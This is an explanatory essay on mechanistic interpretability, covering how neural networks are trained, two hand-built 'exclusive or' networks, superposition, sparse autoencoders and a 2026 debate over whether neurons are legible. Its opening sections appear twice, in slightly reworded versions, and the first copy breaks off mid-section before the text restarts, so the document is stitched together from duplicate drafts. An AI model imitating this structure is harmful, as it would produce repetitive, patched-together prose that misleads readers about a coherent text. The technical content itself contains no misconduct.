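# Why trained neural networks resist explanation in their designers' terms

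## How a network organises itself, and what then lacks an explanation

An artificial neural network is a program that turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers by a long chain of multiplications and additions. The input might stand for a photograph or a sentence, and the output for a label or the next word. Programmers write the details of most software, but for a neural network, engineers write the general form of the calculation. They then collect examples and write a rule that adjusts the numbers inside the calculation until its outputs fit the examples, so the details of the resulting mechanism come from the data and nobody writes them.

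The companies that build the largest networks acknowledge this. In *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), OpenAI says that its staff design the rules of training, not the behaviours that emerge. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic says that its developers do not understand how their models do most of what they do.

Anyone who has a trained network's file can read every number in it. An essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional contrasts neural networks, where the information is perfect and the work lies in making it useful, with living organisms, where getting the information is itself a major obstacle. The file contains no description in the designer's vocabulary, meaning the concepts that the people who build a system use to state its task, its parts and its requirements ("pedestrian", "polite reply", "overdue invoice"). This is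 true even of networks small enough to check by hand.

### Units, weights and activations

The basic part of a network is the unit. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, describe it as a small calculation in two stages. The unit multiplies each of its inputs by an adjustable number, the weight, and adds up the products together with one more adjustable number, the bias. Then it passes the sum through a fixed function whose graph is not a straight line. The result is the unit's activation for that input:

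z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, and a = f(z)

A common choice for f is the rectifier, r(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, a bias of 0.5, and inputs of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the sum is 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.50 = 0.87. This is positive, so the activation is also 0.87.

Engineers arrange units in layers, so that the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers. After training, the weights (which from here on include biases) stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a textbook chapter by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), shows that without the bend in f, a stack of layers reduces to a single linear calculation, so the extra layers add nothing.

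### One step of training

Training means repeatedly changing the weights so as to reduce a measured error on data. The smallest case has one unit with one weight, no bias and no rectifier, so that the output is simply wx. Let the weight be 0.5, the input 2 and the target 3. The output is 1, which is 2 short. For the error, take half the squared difference, the measure that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, used in the report that did much to popularise the method:

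E = ½(3 − wx)² = ½(3 − 1)² = 2

The gradient is the rate at which the error changes as the weight grows:

dE/dw = −(3 − wx)·x = −(3 − 1)·2 = −4

The gradient is −4, so raising the weight lowers the error. The rule multiplies the gradient by a step size that the engineer picks and subtracts the result from the weight. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 0.5 − 0.1·(−4) = 0.9, the output rises from 1 to 1.8, and the error falls from 2 to 0.72. A second step brings the weight to 1.14 and the output to 2.28. Each step closes two fifths of the remaining gap between the output and the target, so the weight approaches 1.5, where the output is exactly 3.

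No concept appears in that arithmetic. The step would be the same whether the 2 stood for hours of rain and the 3 for the rise of a river in centimetres, or the 2 for tablets and the 3 for a change in somebody's pulse.

Training hidden layers takes one more step, because the examples contain no targets for hidden units. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams worked out how to pass the error backwards. Each unit gets an error signal δ, and the weight from unit i to unit j changes by the step size times j's δ times i's activation. A hidden unit's δ is the slope of its function f times a sum over the units it feeds, in which each unit's δ is multiplied by the connecting weight. This is still only multiplication and addition, and the backward pass takes about as much computing as the forward one. Although the mathematics is tidy, the behaviour of the networks it produces often isn't, as the philosopher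 Aaron Sloman observed in 1996 in the newsgroup thread *who first used "scruffy" and "neat"?*.

The designer's concepts do enter the network through the training examples, since somebody decided which photographs count as cats. But the examples specify only what the output layer must produce. As Goodfellow and colleagues point out, the examples don't specify what each of the other layers should do, which is why those layers are called "hidden".

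### Two networks for "exclusive or"

How much the examples leave open becomes plain with a very simple task. "Exclusive or" takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. No single unit of the kind that simply switches on above a threshold can compute it, because no straight line separates the two cases with answer 1 from the two with answer 0. A hidden layer of two units is enough. Here are two networks that do the job:

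- the sum network: r(x₁ + x₂) − 2r(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- the difference network: r(x₁ − x₂) + r(x₂ − x₁)

The first network is the worked example from Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, which Jurafsky and Martin also use. The second has the same layout but different weights. Only the first four rows below are part of the task.

| x₁, x₂ | Sum network | Difference network |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 − 2·0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
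| 0, 1 | 1 − 2·0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 − 2·0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 − 2·1 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1 − 2·0 = 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

The networks agree on the four cases that define the task, and all along the edges of the square that has those cases as its corners. They disagree everywhere inside the square, and at its centre, (0.5, 0.5), they disagree as much as possible.

The two networks also differ internally. In the sum network, one hidden unit adds the inputs, and the other comes on when both inputs are 1 and cancels the total. The difference network's hidden units respond to "the first exceeds the second" and "the second exceeds the first", and its output is the distance between the inputs. It has no unit for "both". The sum network's hidden layer gives identical activations to (0, 1) and (1, 0) but different ones to (0, 0) and (1, 1). The difference network's hidden layer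 gives identical activations to (0, 0) and (1, 1) but different ones to (0, 1) and (1, 0). So a person who knows the task, the layout and all the training examples, and has seen the network get every example right, still does not know which inputs its hidden layer distinguishes.

Neither answer at (0.5, 0.5) is a mistake, since "exclusive or" is not defined there. The case still matters because a network that classifies photographs is used on inputs absent from its training data, and its designers usually do have an answer in mind for those.

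I chose tidy weights, or rather the textbook did; training rarely finds them.

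## How a network organises itself, and what then lacks an explanation

An artificial neural network is a program that turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers through a long chain of multiplications and additions. The input might represent a photograph or a sentence, and the output a label or the next word. Programmers write the details of most software, but a neural network's details come from data. Engineers write the general form of the calculation, collect examples, and write a rule that adjusts the numbers inside the calculation until its outputs fit the examples, so nobody writes the mechanism that results.

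The companies that build the largest networks acknowledge this. OpenAI says in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) that its staff design the rules of training but not the behaviours that emerge. Anthropic concedes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that its developers do not understand how their models do most of the things they do.

Anyone who has a trained network's file can read every number in it. An essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional contrasts neural networks, where the information is perfect and the work lies in making it useful, with living organisms, where getting the information is itself a major obstacle. The file contains no description in the designer's vocabulary, meaning the concepts that the people who build a system use to state its task, its parts and its requirements ("pedestrian", "polite reply", "overdue invoice").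 Such a description is missing even from networks small enough to check by hand.

### Units, weights and activations

The basic part of a network is the unit. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, describe it as a small calculation in two stages. The unit multiplies each of its inputs by an adjustable number, the weight, and adds up the products together with one more adjustable number, the bias. Then it passes the sum through a fixed function whose graph is not a straight line. The result is the unit's activation for that input:

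z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, and a = f(z)

A common choice for f is the rectifier, r(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, a bias of 0.5, and inputs of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the sum is 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.50 = 0.87. The sum is positive, so the activation is also 0.87.

Engineers arrange units in layers, so that the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. After training, the weights (which for most purposes include the biases) stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. As Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016) show in the textbook chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks*, extra layers would add nothing without the bend in f, because the whole stack would be equivalent to a single linear calculation.

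### One step of training

Training means repeatedly changing the weights so as to reduce a measured error on data. The smallest case has one unit with one weight, no bias and no rectifier, so that the output is simply wx. Let the weight be 0.5, the input 2 and the target 3. The output is 1, which is 2 short. For the error, take half the squared difference, the measure that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985) used in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, the report that did much to popularise the method:

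E = ½(3 − wx)² = ½(3 − 1)² = 2

The gradient is the rate at which the error changes as the weight grows:

dE/dw = −(3 − wx)·x = −(3 − 1)·2 = −4

The gradient is negative, so raising the weight lowers the error. The rule moves the weight against the gradient, scaled by a step size that the engineer picks. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 0.5 − 0.1·(−4) = 0.9, the output rises from 1 to 1.8, and the error falls from 2 to 0.72. A second step brings the weight to 1.14 and the output to 2.28. Each step closes two fifths of the remaining gap between the output and its target of 3, so the weight approaches 1.5, where the output would be 3.

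No concept appears in that arithmetic. The step would be exactly the same whether the 2 and the 3 stood for hours of rain and a river's rise in centimetres, or for a number of tablets and a change in somebody's pulse.

Hidden layers need one addition, since no example contains a target for a hidden unit. Rumelhart and colleagues worked out how to pass the error backwards. Each unit gets an error signal δ, and the weight from unit i to unit j changes by the step size times δ at the receiving end times the activation at the sending end. For a hidden unit, δ is the sum of the error signals of the units it feeds, each multiplied by the connecting weight, and the whole multiplied by the slope of the unit's own function f. That is still only multiplication and addition. The mathematics is tidy; the behaviour of the resulting networks often isn't, as the philosopher Aaron Sloman already observed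 in 1996 in a newsgroup thread, *who first used "scruffy" and "neat"?*

The designer's concepts do enter the network through the examples, since somebody decided, for instance, which photographs count as cats. But the examples specify only what the output layer must produce. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the examples don't specify what each of the other layers should do, which is why those layers are called "hidden".

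### Two networks for "exclusive or"

A very simple task is enough to show how much the examples leave open. "Exclusive or" takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. No single unit can compute it, because no straight line separates the two cases with answer 1 from the two with answer 0. A hidden layer of two units will do. Here are two networks that manage it:

- the sum network: r(x₁ + x₂) − 2r(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
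- the difference network: r(x₁ − x₂) + r(x₂ − x₁)

The sum network is the worked example in Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's chapter. The difference network has the same layout but different weights. Only the first four rows below belong to the task.

| x₁, x₂ | Sum network | Difference network |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 − 2·0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 − 2·0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 − 2·0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
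| 1, 1 | 2 − 2·1 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1 − 2·0 = 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

The sum network and the difference network give the same outputs on the four cases that define the task. They also agree along the edges of the square with those cases as its corners, but differ everywhere inside it. At (0.5, 0.5), for example, the sum network gives 1 and the difference network gives 0.

The two networks also differ internally. In the sum network, one hidden unit adds up the inputs, and the other comes on when both inputs are 1 and cancels the total. In the difference network, the hidden units respond to "the first exceeds the second" and "the second exceeds the first", and the output is the distance between the inputs. No unit there detects that both inputs are 1. So a person who knows the task, the layout and all the training examples, and has seen the network get every example right, still does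 not know which distinctions its hidden units encode.

Neither answer at (0.5, 0.5) is a mistake, since "exclusive or" is not defined there. The case still matters because a network that classifies photographs is used on inputs that were not in its training data, and its designers usually do have an answer in mind for those.

Both networks have tidy weights because people picked them. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the result of training depends on the starting values, and that training would usually not find whole numbers like these. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams had already compared a network drawn by hand with a trained one of the same layout. In the hand-drawn network, the single hidden unit comes on when both inputs are on, and then suppresses the output. The trained network solved the task after 558 passes through the four cases, with a hidden unit that comes on when *neither*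 input is on; both weights into that unit were −6.4. They trained networks on the task hundreds of times, and only two runs got stuck.

The weights in such runs must start as small random numbers because, if they all started equal, hidden units connected to the same units would receive identical error signals and remain identical throughout training. What a particular unit does therefore depends partly on a random draw.

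In another task from the same report, the network had to pass eight patterns through three hidden units and reproduce them at the output. Three on-or-off units have exactly eight combinations, so an engineer would expect a binary code, and training often produced one. But in the run that Rumelhart and colleagues printed, four of the eight codes used a hidden unit at 0.5, halfway between off and on, and the network worked just as well.

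### What a written program keeps

A programmer who needed "exclusive or" for a hall light with a switch at each end might write this:

```
def light_is_on(upstairs_switch, downstairs_switch):
    # Flipping either switch must change the light,
    # so that nobody has to cross a dark hall.
    return upstairs_switch != downstairs_switch
```

The names show which things in a house the inputs represent, and the comment records the author's reason. A colleague who wonders about an input of 0.5 can see that an ordinary switch has no such position. If somebody later fits dimmers, the colleague can work out what the author would have wanted. The colleague could not answer either question from the six connection weights of the difference network (1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1).

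Real software often falls short of this. Comments go stale, and companies ship compiled programs with the names stripped out. Still, a person who reverse-engineers a compiled program is trying to recover something that another person wrote, whereas a trained network has no such original.

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) anticipated this. He proposed programming something like a child's mind instead of an adult's, then educating it, partly by rewards and punishments. He wrote that the teacher of such a machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", although still able to some extent to predict the pupil's behaviour. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the aim is to have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at each moment, though he added that people achieve this only with a struggle.

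He also dealt with the apparent paradox that a machine's rules can change even though they determine how it will react whatever its history. He answered that some rules stay fixed, while the ones that change in learning are valid only temporarily. In a neural network, the learning rule stays fixed while the weights change. He described learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher, and thought there were probably very many satisfactory solutions, of which the two "exclusive or" networks give a small example.

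### Two senses of "self-organising"

Researchers use "self-organising" in a narrow sense and a broad one. In the narrow sense it means learning without targets, and the best-known examples are the maps that Teuvo Kohonen described in the early 1980s. *Kohonen's Network Model*, a textbook chapter, describes how an input signal excites a layer of units and how interactions between the units confine the response to one small zone. The layer becomes a map when the position of that zone shifts smoothly with some feature of the input, such as the pitch of a sound. Similar pitches then excite neighbouring zones, although nobody has assigned zones to pitches.

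In the broad sense, a network is self-organising if it forms its own internal structure from data, whether or not the data include targets. The trained "exclusive or" network qualifies because it formed its unit for "neither" during training, although Rumelhart and colleagues supplied its targets. This sense is the useful one for questions about explanation because the missing description is of the hidden layers, which have no targets in either case.

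A network that organises itself can still be explained. In a Kohonen map, a person can look up which pitch excites which place, and the layout is easy to understand. Explanation becomes difficult when the structure that forms does not correspond so conveniently to anything people already describe.

### What people want from an explanation

Chirimuuta (2018), in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, takes up an observation by the neuroscientists Gao and Ganguli. For an artificial network, they point out, researchers know every connection, the behaviour of every unit, the learning rule and the entire training history, and yet they lack a meaningful understanding of how it works. They also lack a benchmark for what such an understanding would be. (Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording would look for it in the training recipe rather than in the finished weights.)

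Part of the difficulty is that "explain this network" can be a request for at least four different things.

One thing missing is a name for each part, a word for what it responds to. In the small networks, a person can easily find one by writing a unit's activations beside the four cases and looking for a word that fits, such as "both" or "neither". But the word comes from the person's description of the inputs. A weight of −6.4 has no word attached, and the same weights would work equally well if the inputs were light switches or the results of two medical tests. For the hidden unit at 0.5 in the eight-pattern network, even a full description of the inputs suggests no obvious name.

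Another kind of explanation is a procedure that a person can follow. In one sense the weights already specify a procedure of repeated multiplying, adding and rectifying, but with billions of weights it is useless as an explanation, which must be much shorter than the network itself. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from weights and activations how a trained network computes its outputs, and many of its practitioners assume that a shorter procedure exists. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) sets out their working assumptions: networks encode the variables of a computation in their activations, successive layers combine these variables in structured circuits, and the circuits together implement algorithms that people can describe at some level.

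Even if all that is true, the weights may not determine *which* algorithm the network runs. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on a network that computes "exclusive or" with two hidden layers of three units each, and so 18 connections. They searched exhaustively for circuits, here meaning parts of the network that still give every answer correctly when run alone. They found 85 circuits and, for each, an average of about 536 ways to read its units as logic gates consistently with the activations. They also started from two candidate formulas for "exclusive or" and looked for places in the network where each formula's intermediate steps might be computed. Both formulas fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 places.

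Some of these readings differ only trivially, because Méloux and colleagues count a circuit with one extra idle connection as a different circuit. The number of readings also fell when they trained a network on several logical tasks at once. Even so, two different formulas passed the same strict test in a network whose weights were all known. This may not matter, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge, to someone who only wants an explanation to predict the network's behaviour and help control it, but it matters to someone who wants to know what the network is doing.

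The person who wants prediction is asking for answers to "what if" questions. The weights can answer these one at a time, since anyone can change the input and run the network again. Chirimuuta draws on a stricter standard from the philosopher Henk de Regt, who counts a theory as intelligible if scientists can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing the exact calculation. For example, anyone who sees that the difference network computes the distance between its inputs can tell that adding the same amount to both will never change the output, whatever the inputs are. Someone with only the weights could run a million pairs of inputs and still have no guarantee about the next. (The sum network lacks this property, since going from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) takes its output from 0 to 1.) Turing's teacher, who can partly predict the pupil while knowing little of its insides, has some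 answers of this kind but no procedure, so the two requests are distinct.

Finally, people want an explanation to be complete, leaving out nothing that matters. "It computes exclusive or" is true of both small networks but omits everything they do inside the square. "It computes the distance between its inputs" is complete for the difference network, as one line of algebra proves, because r(z) + r(−z) equals the absolute value of z for every number z. Researchers have no such identity for large networks. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that they also have no accepted measure of whether an interpretation is faithful or complete. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's attention as shifting accordingly, from what researchers can observe inside a model to how those observations support an explanation.

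The weights contain every fact about the calculation, but only because nothing has been selected. To find out whether a proposed explanation has missed something, somebody would have to compare it with the weights, and for a large network that comparison would have to cover far more inputs than anyone can try.

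## Why the parts of a trained network are hard to name

The hidden units of the small "exclusive or" networks were easy to name. Those of a large network would be too, if each one responded to a single thing that people have a word for. Researchers have known since the 1980s that training does not have to produce such units, and in late 2026 they were still arguing about how often it does.

### Concepts spread over several units

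In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton trained a small network on two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. He gave it a person and a relationship, such as "Colin" and "aunt", and trained it to output the right relative. Each of the 24 people had a separate input unit, so the input did not encode anyone's nationality or age. These 24 units fed a hidden layer of only six units, so the network had to represent each person as a pattern across those six.

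Hinton could name several of the trained units. One separated the English from the Italians, another tracked a person's generation, and another tracked their branch of the family. The network could also complete facts about the families that he had held back from training.

This is a distributed representation, meaning that each person is a pattern over several units and each unit helps represent many people. Such a representation can be intelligible, as "generation" is a good name for a unit. Units are harder to name when they help represent things that have nothing obvious in common. The concepts a network computes with need not correspond to its individual units, a general point that *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces to Paul Smolensky, also in 1986.

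### The neuron for cats and cars

The best-known case is a unit, or neuron, labeled 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers built in 2014. *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, reported that this neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron that responds to several things that seem unrelated to an observer is called polysemantic.

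A neuron that responds to both cats and cars might represent something they share, such as sleekness. *What are polysemantic neurons*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, describes how to test this. Other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets, should then excite the neuron too, so a researcher can generate many images that excite it strongly and look for snakes and ferrets among them. According to the explainer, researchers ran experiments like this and got only cats and cars.

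Neurons in language models looked harder to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a model with a single layer of 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A rater scored each neuron from 0 to 14 on how well its activations fitted a hypothesis about its meaning. The median score was 0, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis.

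Polysemanticity is only an observation, and it has several possible causes. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, warns against confusing polysemanticity with superposition, the explanation most of the field came to accept.

### How two neurons can hold three features

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, whether or not people have a word for it. The activations of two neurons can be plotted as a point in a plane, and a feature can be any direction in that plane, not only the two axes. If the features are at right angles to each other, the network can store as many features as it has neurons without interference. Superposition means storing more features than there are neurons, using directions that are not quite at right angles.

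Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built networks small enough to show this completely. The simplest arrangement puts three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores a feature by adding that feature's direction to the activations. It reads the feature back by multiplying the activations by that direction, coordinate by coordinate, and summing the products. A rectifier then sets negative results to zero.

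| Features present | Activations | Readings for A, B, C | After the rectifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature occurs alone, the network recovers it perfectly. When two occur together, the network identifies the right pair but recovers each at half strength. When all three occur, they cancel and the network recovers none of them.

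Whether this is a good bargain depends on how rare the features are. Suppose each one is present in a share p of the inputs, independently of the others. A network without superposition could give A and B a neuron each and always read C as absent. Its squared error would be 1 whenever C is present, so p on average. With the three-way arrangement, the squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 when exactly two features are present and 3 when all of them are, which gives an average of

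3p²(1 − p) · 0.5 + p³ · 3 = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

If each feature appears in one input in a hundred, this comes to about 0.00015, against 0.01 for the network that ignores C, so the packed network does about 66 times better. If each feature appears in half of all inputs, the packed network does slightly worse (0.56 against 0.5). The two do equally well when each feature appears in about 46% of inputs. Most properties of texts are very rare, and rare properties seldom occur together. Few sentences mention a ferret, for example, and hardly any of those also mention a tax return.

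Training produces such arrangements without anyone designing them. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an essay in the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, describes an experiment with 400 concepts and 30 neurons. When the concepts were common, the network gave 30 of them one neuron each and mostly failed the task. As the concepts became rarer, it packed four into every three neurons, as the corners of a tetrahedron, then three into two, as in the table above, and then two into one. When they were rarer still, it packed eight into every three neurons, as the corners of a solid called the square antiprism.

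In the table's arrangement, the first neuron takes the value 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C, so no single word describes it. Turning all three directions by 20 degrees would leave every reading the same but change how both neurons respond to A, B and C, so what each neuron responds to is largely arbitrary.

That last step depends on the two storage neurons having no rectifier of their own; the example applies one only at the read-out. If a rectifier acted on each neuron separately, rotating the directions would change the results, so the neurons' own axes would be special. Much of the later argument is about which parts of a real network resemble this toy example.

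### Training a second network to find the features

If features are directions and not neurons, somebody has to find the directions. The usual tool since 2023 has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the first one's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. The work goes roughly like this:

1. Run the model on a large body of text and save the activations of one layer. Each word, or piece of a word, yields a list of numbers x.
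2. Feed x into a hidden layer that is much wider than x. For each dictionary entry this produces a strength f, by the usual weights, biases and rectifier. Most strengths should come out as zero.
3. Multiply each entry's own fixed direction d by its strength, and add up the results: x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …
4. Adjust all the weights, by the same gradient rule that trained the original model, so as to reduce |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …). The first term penalises a poor copy and the second penalises the use of many entries. The engineer picks λ, and so decides how much accuracy to give up for a shorter sum.
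5. For each entry, collect the passages where its strength is greatest. A person or a language model reads them and writes a label. To check the label, somebody who sees nothing else uses it to predict the entry's strength on fresh passages.

No word plays any part until step 5, when a reader supplies one.

The labels were often very good. Bricken and colleagues rated a dictionary of about 4,000 entries the same way as the 512 neurons, and the median score was 12, up from 0 for the neurons. Researchers then applied the method to much larger models. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary on a Stanford site, grants that the intuition behind the method is fairly clear and precise, but repeats the complaint that training these dictionaries is more art than science.

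### How far the dictionary belongs to the network

A good label shows only that an entry responds to something a person can recognise. There are several reasons to doubt that the original network uses that entry as a part.

If an autoencoder finds the network's own features, a second run should find the same ones. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained several autoencoders on the same activations from the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. Each autoencoder learned about 131,000 features, but the runs shared only about 30% of them. The network may have far more features than any one autoencoder can learn, so that each run finds a different sample of real ones. In that case, no single run gives a complete list of the network's parts.

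The entries also depend on how many the engineer allows. Bricken and colleagues found one entry for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits, in a small dictionary. A larger dictionary for the same layer had three: one for letters, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. Researchers call this feature splitting, and nothing in the method determines where it should stop. Arora and colleagues list both this and a related fault, absorption. For example, an entry for "begins with S" may stay off for the word "short", because a separate entry for "short" already covers it and the penalty in step 4 is lower for one entry than for two. The label "begins with S" is then almost always correct, but it fails in cases that people are unlikely to check.

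In a control experiment, dictionaries fitted to networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, also score well on several common measures. This may be because text itself has many rare properties, and a random network largely preserves that structure. Some dictionary entries from trained models clearly reflect learned computation, but an average score over a whole dictionary can't distinguish them from entries that only describe the text.

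The rewritten activations are also imperfect copies of the originals. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when a researcher puts them back into a language model in place of the originals, the model usually gets as bad at predicting the next word as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing. He suspected that many people had missed this because papers reported the loss (the measured prediction error) on a linear scale. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, because the lower the loss already is, the more computing it takes to reduce it further. His estimate was for replacing one layer, and tracing a computation through dictionary entries requires replacing several.

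The form of the dictionary may itself be wrong for some features. An entry is a straight direction, which suits a property that is simply more or less present. In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues found the days of the week arranged in a circle in the activations of language models, a sensible shape for something that returns to its start after seven steps. If only one entry may be active at a time, eight entries spaced evenly round a circle leave an error of up to 38% of the radius (the sine of 22.5 degrees), and eighty entries still leave 4%. So a larger dictionary keeps improving the copy by cutting the circle into smaller pieces, each with a plausible label, and no entry represents the circle. Bhalla and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability, took up the subject in May 2026 in *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* ("SAE" is short for sparse autoencoder.)

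The tool can still be useful without showing the parts the trained network is made of, but the names it gives researchers apply to a second network.

### Cammarata's challenge

On 15 October 2026 Cammarata, who had helped report the cat-and-car neuron, argued that the detour had been largely unnecessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he calls a working hypothesis, he says that the field misread its classic evidence and that a network's own neurons are its legible parts.

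Cammarata began with neuron 4e:55. After years of looking at its images, he spent a few seconds asking what one thing they might show, and saw a V shape that matched both the pointed face of a cat and the front of a car seen at an angle. The same neuron responds to V-shaped flames and the faces of foxes, while rounded shapes push its activation the other way, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that a pool table excites it but a dobermann's face and a snail's shell do not. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V underlies both. This is a more careful claim than the earlier wording, "not a cat and car neuron".

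Another piece of evidence from 2020 was a circuit, a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. In this circuit, a car feature seemed to spread across a group of neurons for dogs. Cammarata and Olah interpreted this as superposition, with the network storing the car feature in an unlikely combination of neurons from which later layers could read it back. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. This is a serious objection, because packing three features into two neurons is useless unless later layers can read them back. He knows of no other published circuit with the right structure to show superposition.

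His most direct test used the last layer of InceptionV1, where he had once found almost no neurons he could interpret. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later design improvements meant to help deep layers learn. He judges 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons in the new version easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons causes mixing, neurons in the smaller versions should mix more unrelated things. Instead, they covered broader categories. For example, one neuron covered many kinds of car, while the larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds. The ratings are his own, but the pattern across sizes is evidence against superposition that does not depend on how he interpreted any single image.

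He proposes that most of the remaining oddities come from recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts responding to new patterns related to those it already detects as training proceeds. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", a phrase that doesn't contain "iy" at all. Each step is reasonable, but someone who sees only the final state finds two triggers that seem unrelated.

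He then turned to whole language models. Neurons in many current models can take large negative as well as large positive values, and the two ends may have different jobs, so Cammarata counts them separately as "poles". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Roughly 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He also returned to GPT-2 XL, an older model from OpenAI on which he had worked in 2023. The comparison looks dramatic until one asks what each project counted:

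| Model | Year | What counted as success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, all 307,200 neurons | 2023 | A short machine-written description captures over half the variation in the neuron's activations | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, random sample of 500 | 2026 | The neuron has one main meaning | about 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2026 | The pole has one main job | about 90% |

With 500 neurons, the sampling error is about four points either way, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% is far too large to be chance. But the standard changed along with the tools, and a neuron can have one main meaning and still vary in ways that a short description fails to predict. Nobody has published scores for the 2026 descriptions under the 2023 rule, which would settle how much of the rise is real.

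Cammarata acknowledges that such numbers are soft, because they depend on what an auditor counts as one thing and on how weak an activation the auditor considers. One neuron responds most strongly to Donald Trump, but it also responds more weakly to campaign hats and to people around him. Another neuron, for the *Titanic*, appeared to have unrelated functions until he noticed that it often anticipated the word "boat". The tool missed this because it examined only the preceding text. He would have preferred to leave out the single score, but early readers of the essay felt lost without one.

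### What neurons do when researchers switch them off

A label written from examples describes what activates a neuron or dictionary entry. Several groups have turned to interventions, which give a different kind of evidence.

Arora and colleagues had already asked whether circuits made of plain neurons must be larger than circuits made of dictionary entries. They used Llama 3.1 8B and sentences that test grammatical agreement, such as "The parents …", where the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". They ranked the neurons by their influence on this difference in probability, kept the top few, and set everything else in the layers under study to its average value. The chosen set is faithful if the difference remains. In the reverse test, they set only the chosen neurons to their average values, and the set is complete if the difference disappears.

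About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons came close to perfect on both tests. That is as small as the circuits built from sparse autoencoders, but it doesn't need a second network or leave out anything that such a network fails to capture.

Earlier researchers had reached the opposite result partly because they looked at the output of a layer, after it has mixed its neurons together. Arora and colleagues looked at the activations before the mixing and got circuits about a hundred times smaller. They suggest this is because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons' own axes special. They closed the remaining gap by replacing the usual method of estimating influence. On a harder task, where the model has to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, they found small sets of neurons for the intermediate step, and changing them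 changed the answer.

The result removes one of the main reasons for preferring a learned dictionary, although the parts of a small circuit may still be hard to name. The agreement test also covers only four sentence patterns, with 40 test pairs each.

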